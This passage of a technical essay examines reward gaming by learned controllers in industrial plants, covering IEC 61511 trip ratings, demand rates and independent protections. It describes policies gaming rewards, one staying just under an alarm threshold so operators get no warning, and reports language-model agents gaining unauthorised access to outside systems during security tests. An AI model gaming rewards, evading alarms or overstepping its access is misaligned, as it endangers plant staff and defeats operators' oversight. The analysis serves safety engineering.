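A gaming policy doesn't fit either of their definitions, however. Its reward follows the plant's performance most of the time, which is why the developers accepted it, and departs from it only in certain states. Unlike an adversary, the policy isn't trying to do harm. Training favours states that earn more reward, so it doesn't steer the policy toward a dangerous state that earns nothing extra. An auditor can therefore narrow the search to high-reward states, which a defender against a human attacker can't do. Correcting the reward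 also removes the policy's incentive, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who wants a blackout.

Some human attackers don't want to do harm, so a lack of malice doesn't cleanly separate a policy that games its reward from an attacker. *ANALYSE* (2023) describes a simulation tool for studying attacks on energy systems, which includes a local market where a grid operator buys reactive power to control the voltage. The paper cites earlier studies showing that such markets are open to attacks for profit. An attacker might cause a voltage problem to be paid for solving it. A policy trained to maximise trading income could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, although *ANALYSE* is cited here only as evidence that the market is vulnerable, not as a case of gaming.

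Human attackers and trained policies differ more reliably in how they respond to defences. A human attacker can study an alarm, disable it and strike several systems at once. A policy with fixed weights can't change its approach after deployment, and it can't alter a float switch that isn't among its outputs. Retraining weakens this difference. If the simulator reduces the reward whenever an alarm sounds, training may produce a policy that stays just below the alarm's threshold, so operators receive no warning even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

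Language-model agents are closer to an adversary in that they can look for new ways of acting. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task.

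A process controller has no such beliefs. It turns a fixed set of measurements into a fixed set of commands, using the same calculation in a simulator and on a real chiller. It can't write a program, look for a password or contact a system that its developers didn't connect. The incidents therefore provide almost no evidence about how often process controllers game their rewards. They matter for a plant whose owner plans to connect a language-model agent to the control system, because the possible commands are then much harder to list. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

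### Is gaming a likelier origin than attack?

Neither method can answer this question, so the answer has to come from the record. CCE deliberately ranks events by their consequences, regardless of how likely an attack is, and STPA analyzes the worst case without estimating its probability.

There is a reasonable case for attributing a dangerous command to specification gaming rather than an attack. No intruder was involved when Zhao and colleagues found impossible free cooling, when Guo and colleagues' policy turned down a fan until the room overheated, or when the Swiss tokamak's coils were strained. An attack needs someone with a motive, skill and access, while gaming needs only a flaw that can be found during training, and flaws are common. Commands produced by gaming also look routine, so some cases may have gone unrecognised.

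The recorded cases of actual harm had causes other than specification gaming. A power interruption and pumps that failed to start wrecked the turbine, intruders caused the Ukrainian power cuts, and the Warsaw crash followed from a rule that people had written. None of the gaming cases described above led to a reported accident, and most happened in simulation. The guidance from CISA and its partners also mentions no accident traced to a learned controller, though it is advice on using AI, not a register of accidents. An investigator without access to the reward and the training model might also record gaming as an ordinary control error. So the absence of known accidents from gaming is only moderate evidence that none has happened.

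The record is also short because few plants let a learned policy choose commands, and those that do keep it within tight bounds, as Luo and colleagues did. Most of the uses of AI that CISA lists for industrial sites are predictions and advice, such as spotting early signs of a fault or forecasting maintenance. The closest to direct control are small pre-trained models that run on local controllers for tasks such as balancing loads. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

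Because so few plants use learned controllers, an attack could be the more likely origin of a harmful command across the industry even if gaming is the more likely origin at the plants that use them. As an invented example, suppose that ten of 10,000 plants have a learned policy in control, and that each year intruders send a harmful command at one plant in 1,000, while a learned policy does so at one in ten of the plants it controls. Intruders would then send ten harmful commands a year across the industry, and gaming would produce one. At a plant with a learned policy, however, gaming would be 100 times more likely than an attack. The comparison at a single plant is the relevant one for an auditor, but nobody has published the rates needed to make it.

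The likely source also depends on the kind of command. If a learned controller keeps repeating an odd but permitted setpoint, and the replay reproduces it, the policy is a far more likely source than an intruder. For a command that could injure someone or destroy a machine, the evidence doesn't support the claim that gaming is the more likely source. In the known cases, gaming wasted energy, overheated a simulated room or strained a machine. Inferring that it could cause a serious accident requires a further assumption.

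A review of AI risks can easily overlook specification gaming. CISA's guidance, for example, has a table of ten risks that includes cyberattacks, poor data, models that become less accurate over time and operators who rely too heavily on AI, but it has no entry for a flawed reward, although it describes the list as incomplete. Several of its recommendations to owners would still help, such as setting safe operating bounds, checking AI outputs against other sensors and defining thresholds for returning to conventional control.

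Its advice on anomaly detection needs an adjustment for learned policies. Anomaly detection software learns what is normal and raises an alarm when something differs. If it learns from a period when the policy was already holding a setpoint at its minimum all day, it will treat that as normal. The owner should collect the baseline while the old controller is running, and expect some false alarms whenever the new policy finds a better way to run the plant.

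## What independent protection has to cover

Independent protection, such as a float switch that cuts the power to a pump, can stop a dangerous command whether it came from an intruder, a fault or a policy gaming its reward. But the protection sometimes fails, so a plant's safety also depends on how often the protection has to act. A learned controller can make it act more often, even if the protection is unchanged.

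### How engineers rate a trip

The main automatic protection on hazardous processes is the safety instrumented system. Its sensors detect a dangerous condition, a logic unit determines whether to act, and final elements such as valves bring the plant to a safe state. The governing standard in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the first edition, since revised, IEC (2003) calls each protective task a safety instrumented function. One function might open a vent valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Engineers usually call such an action a trip, and each occasion that requires one is a demand.

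A function's rating depends on its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it won't work when needed. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 up to 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 2 covers 0.001 up to 0.01. These ratings are meant for low-demand functions, which HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, describes as acting no more than once a year.

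Much of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) comes from hidden faults. For example, a vent valve that has rusted shut looks normal until something tries to open it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a fault grows until a test reveals it and someone repairs it. For a simple function with λ dangerous faults a year and a full test every T years, the average PFD is about λT/2. With one dangerous fault per century and a yearly test, the average PFD is about 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005.

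Multiplying the PFD by the number of demands gives the frequency of hazardous events. With one demand every ten years, it is

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

or one event in 2,000 years. Suppose a learned controller then saves energy by running close to the trip point, which raises the demands to 0.9 a year:

0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 a year

That is nine times as many hazardous events, although the protection is unchanged and still counts as low-demand.

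Above one demand a year, this multiplication no longer works. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, applies it to a function with 100 demands a year and a PFD of 0.02. The answer is two hazardous events a year, even though the function develops a dangerous fault only once in 25 years. That is impossible, because a hazardous event requires a failed trip as well as a demand. A better formula for a simple function with D demands a year is

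H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

The table applies both methods to the function with a PFD of 0.005.

| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, by multiplication | Hazardous events a year, by the better formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The frequency of hazardous events levels off at 0.01 a year, 20 times its original value. At that point nearly every hidden fault in the trip leads to a hazardous event, because the next demand comes before the next test.

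The function's rating also falls, from SIL 2 when demands are rare to SIL 1 when they are frequent, even though the hardware is the same. For frequent demands, the standard sets the levels by dangerous failures per hour, and 0.01 failures a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which falls in the SIL 1 range. A plant that still needs SIL 2 may have to buy more equipment. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, point out that above one demand a year, a SIL 2 function has to keep working after any single hardware fault.

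They add that the current standard lets designers use either measure for frequent demands and gives no guidance on choosing. In their example, a designer who kept using PFD at 20 demands a year would need about 36 proof tests a year, enough to wear out the equipment.

### Why a gaming policy has no failure rate

These formulas treat demands as random events, which suits demands caused by worn-out parts. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large number of valves fail at a fairly steady rate. IEC contrasts such random hardware failures with systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a mistake in a specification. Only a change to the design or procedures removes the cause, and according to the standard, these failures cannot be quantified statistically.

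Gaming is a systematic failure. The policy is working as trained, so replacing the computer wouldn't help, and the policy will give the same command whenever the plant returns to the same state. The risk therefore depends on how often that state occurs. Suppose a policy overloads a chiller whenever the outdoor temperature exceeds 35 °C. The chiller's trip might be needed a dozen times in a hot year and never in a mild one, so the average over past years would be a poor guide to the next heatwave.

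The demands may also come when the protection is least reliable. If a cold spell both prompts the bad command and freezes the pipe to the trip's pressure sensor, the trip's probability of failure on demand is far above its yearly average on those days. Copies of one policy at several sites would also share the flaw. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, mentions this kind of common-cause failure.

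After a trip, the standard normally requires the plant to stay in its safe state until someone resets it. If the operators restart without finding the cause, a gaming policy can soon trip the plant again. A sensible rule is to keep the policy off after any trip until someone has found its cause.

Under IEC 61511, a designer may not assume that an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard, has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. That is about 0.09 a year, or one every 11 years. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls the sentence that sets this limit probably the most argued-over in the standard. The limit doesn't show that any particular controller is that reliable. A designer who used this rate with a protective system whose probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005 would expect about 0.0004 hazardous events a year. If the policy caused ten demands a year, the true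 figure would be more than 20 times higher.

HSE expects designers to support the rate they claim with experience from similar applications, a reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained policy has little such evidence, and the three nuclear regulators state that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. HSE also classes the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel, so it needs its own risk assessment. More specific standards are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, but it is a technical report, and a follow-on document of worked examples was still a draft in April 2026.

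A short trial can't establish the demand rate. Even if demands were random, three months without a demand would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 12 a year. Ruling out more than 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a demand. The trial would also give no information about states that didn't occur during it. The standard requires owners to compare the real demand rate with the one they assumed, but waiting for trips is slow. Logging how often and how closely the plant approaches each trip point, under the policy and under the old rules, gives an earlier warning.

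### Damage that a trip doesn't prevent

IEC 61511 defines harm as injury to people, including injury that follows from damage to property or the environment. A note adds that considering financial losses may also be worthwhile. A safety system can therefore meet the standard and still let a controller ruin a machine, as long as nobody gets hurt.

Slow damage is especially hard for a trip to prevent, because a trip acts when a measurement crosses a limit. No single pump start is dangerous, but thousands of extra starts wear out the motor. Moisture can collect on electronics while every temperature is within its normal range. The cheapest policy for Google's simulated office building set the boiler water to 37 °C. In cold weather, running a conventional gas boiler that cool would let acidic moisture condense from its exhaust, which can corrode the metal over months. The boiler's safety trips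 would probably not respond, because they mostly guard against overheating and flame failure. These hazards are all inferred.

Counters protect better against such damage. The control system can record pump starts per day, or the hours a surface was below the dew point, and alert maintenance staff when the total exceeds an agreed limit.

A trip can also cause harm when it works correctly, because on a real plant it cuts off the supply, whereas in training it may only end an episode. If a policy trips a chiller ten times a year and each restart takes four hours, the building loses 40 hours of cooling, even with protection that works 99.5% of the time. Under the standard, designers set a maximum rate for spurious trips, which happen when the protection acts without a real demand. Trips that the policy causes are responses to real demands, so they don't count towards that maximum.

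Shutdowns that are safe individually can also be dangerous when they happen together. IEC gives the example of several units venting to one flare at the same time. Copies of the same policy could cause this by responding the same way to the same weather. A learned system can also cause more trips without controlling anything. In a hypothetical case from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and places extra demands on its safety systems.

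### What each protection requires

Limits on commands are the simplest protection, but someone has to know the safe range in advance. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, accepts fixed limits as sufficient only if every combination of values inside them is safe. That can be hard to achieve. Suppose water enters a chiller at 12 °C and must leave no colder than 4 °C. Removing 1,000 kW of heat at full load then takes a flow of at least 30 kg per second, while removing 300 kW takes only 9. A fixed minimum of 9 kg per second would allow freezing at full load. Raising it to 30 would prevent that, but at the lower load the pump would use about 37 times as much power as necessary, because pump power rises with the cube of speed.

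A minimum that varies with the load solves both problems, but it requires a trustworthy load measurement. Limits on the rate of change prevent sudden swings and give operators time to react. They don't stop a policy from reaching a bad value slowly or from cycling continuously within the permitted rate.

To use independent sensors, someone must identify the dangerous physical state and install, calibrate and test an instrument that measures it, but no one has to predict the bad command. HSE advises measuring that state as directly as possible. For a cooling circuit, this means measuring the water flow instead of checking that the pump is on, since a pump can run against a closed valve. In a stirred reactor, operators can detect a lost blade from the torque on the stirrer but not from its speed.

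The trip's sensor should also be separate from the one the policy uses. If both use the same thermometer and it reads 5 °C too low, the policy can overheat the process while the trip receives a normal reading. IEC restricts such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. HSE also recommends comparing the two readings, which can reveal a drifting sensor before anything goes wrong.

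The policy's own confidence estimate is not independent protection. Google's cooling system discards low-confidence commands, which is a useful precaution, but Adelard warns against treating such a score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. A safety filter that relies on the same plant model as the policy has a similar weakness.

Mechanical devices depend least on the software. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, whatever the controller commands. It has to be large enough for the highest flow the policy could cause, and someone has to inspect it for blockages. In an oil and gas project that King describes, designers expected few demands on a pressure trip until the operators estimated 22 a year. A bursting disc and a rupture-pin valve backed up the trip, each with an assumed failure probability of one in 100. If their failures are independent,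 the two devices reduce the frequency of accidents by a factor of 10,000. Largely because of them, a SIL 1 trip was enough to meet a target of one accident in a million years. Mechanical devices suit quantities such as pressure, level and speed, but they can't detect that a pump is starting too often.

### Do tight limits remove the savings?

Adelard acknowledges that restricting an AI system's outputs loses some of the benefit of using one, so an owner may object that a controller confined to a narrow range can't save much. Google accepted this loss in its data centres, and Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that the company planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

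The cooling projects suggest that a controller can still achieve worthwhile savings when it has to operate within limits. Luo and colleagues achieved savings of 9% and 13% with a controller that had to respect 24 limits on the plant's measurements as well as limits on its own commands. Neither project reports testing the same controller with looser limits, so nobody knows how much more it might have saved.

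The objection also applies more to some protections than to others. A relief valve or a well-placed trip adds almost nothing to energy use while the plant runs normally. Most of the lost savings come from limits on everyday commands, and a limit that follows the load, like the one on the chiller's water flow, reduces savings less than a fixed one.

The objection is strongest where the saving comes from running close to a trip point. Staying further away would reduce the saving, but the owner should also subtract the cost of the extra trips. If each trip costs $50,000 in lost supply, raising demands on the protection system from 0.1 to 0.9 a year costs $40,000 a year, before counting any accidents. A controller that saves $30,000 a year in electricity by running this close would therefore lose money overall.

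In some plants, a learned controller may save too little within safe limits to justify using it. Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe if every permitted output were safe, so safe limits alone are no reason to use AI. The owner should test the old rules, or a simple optimiser, within the same limits. The plant doesn't need the learned controller if either saves as much.
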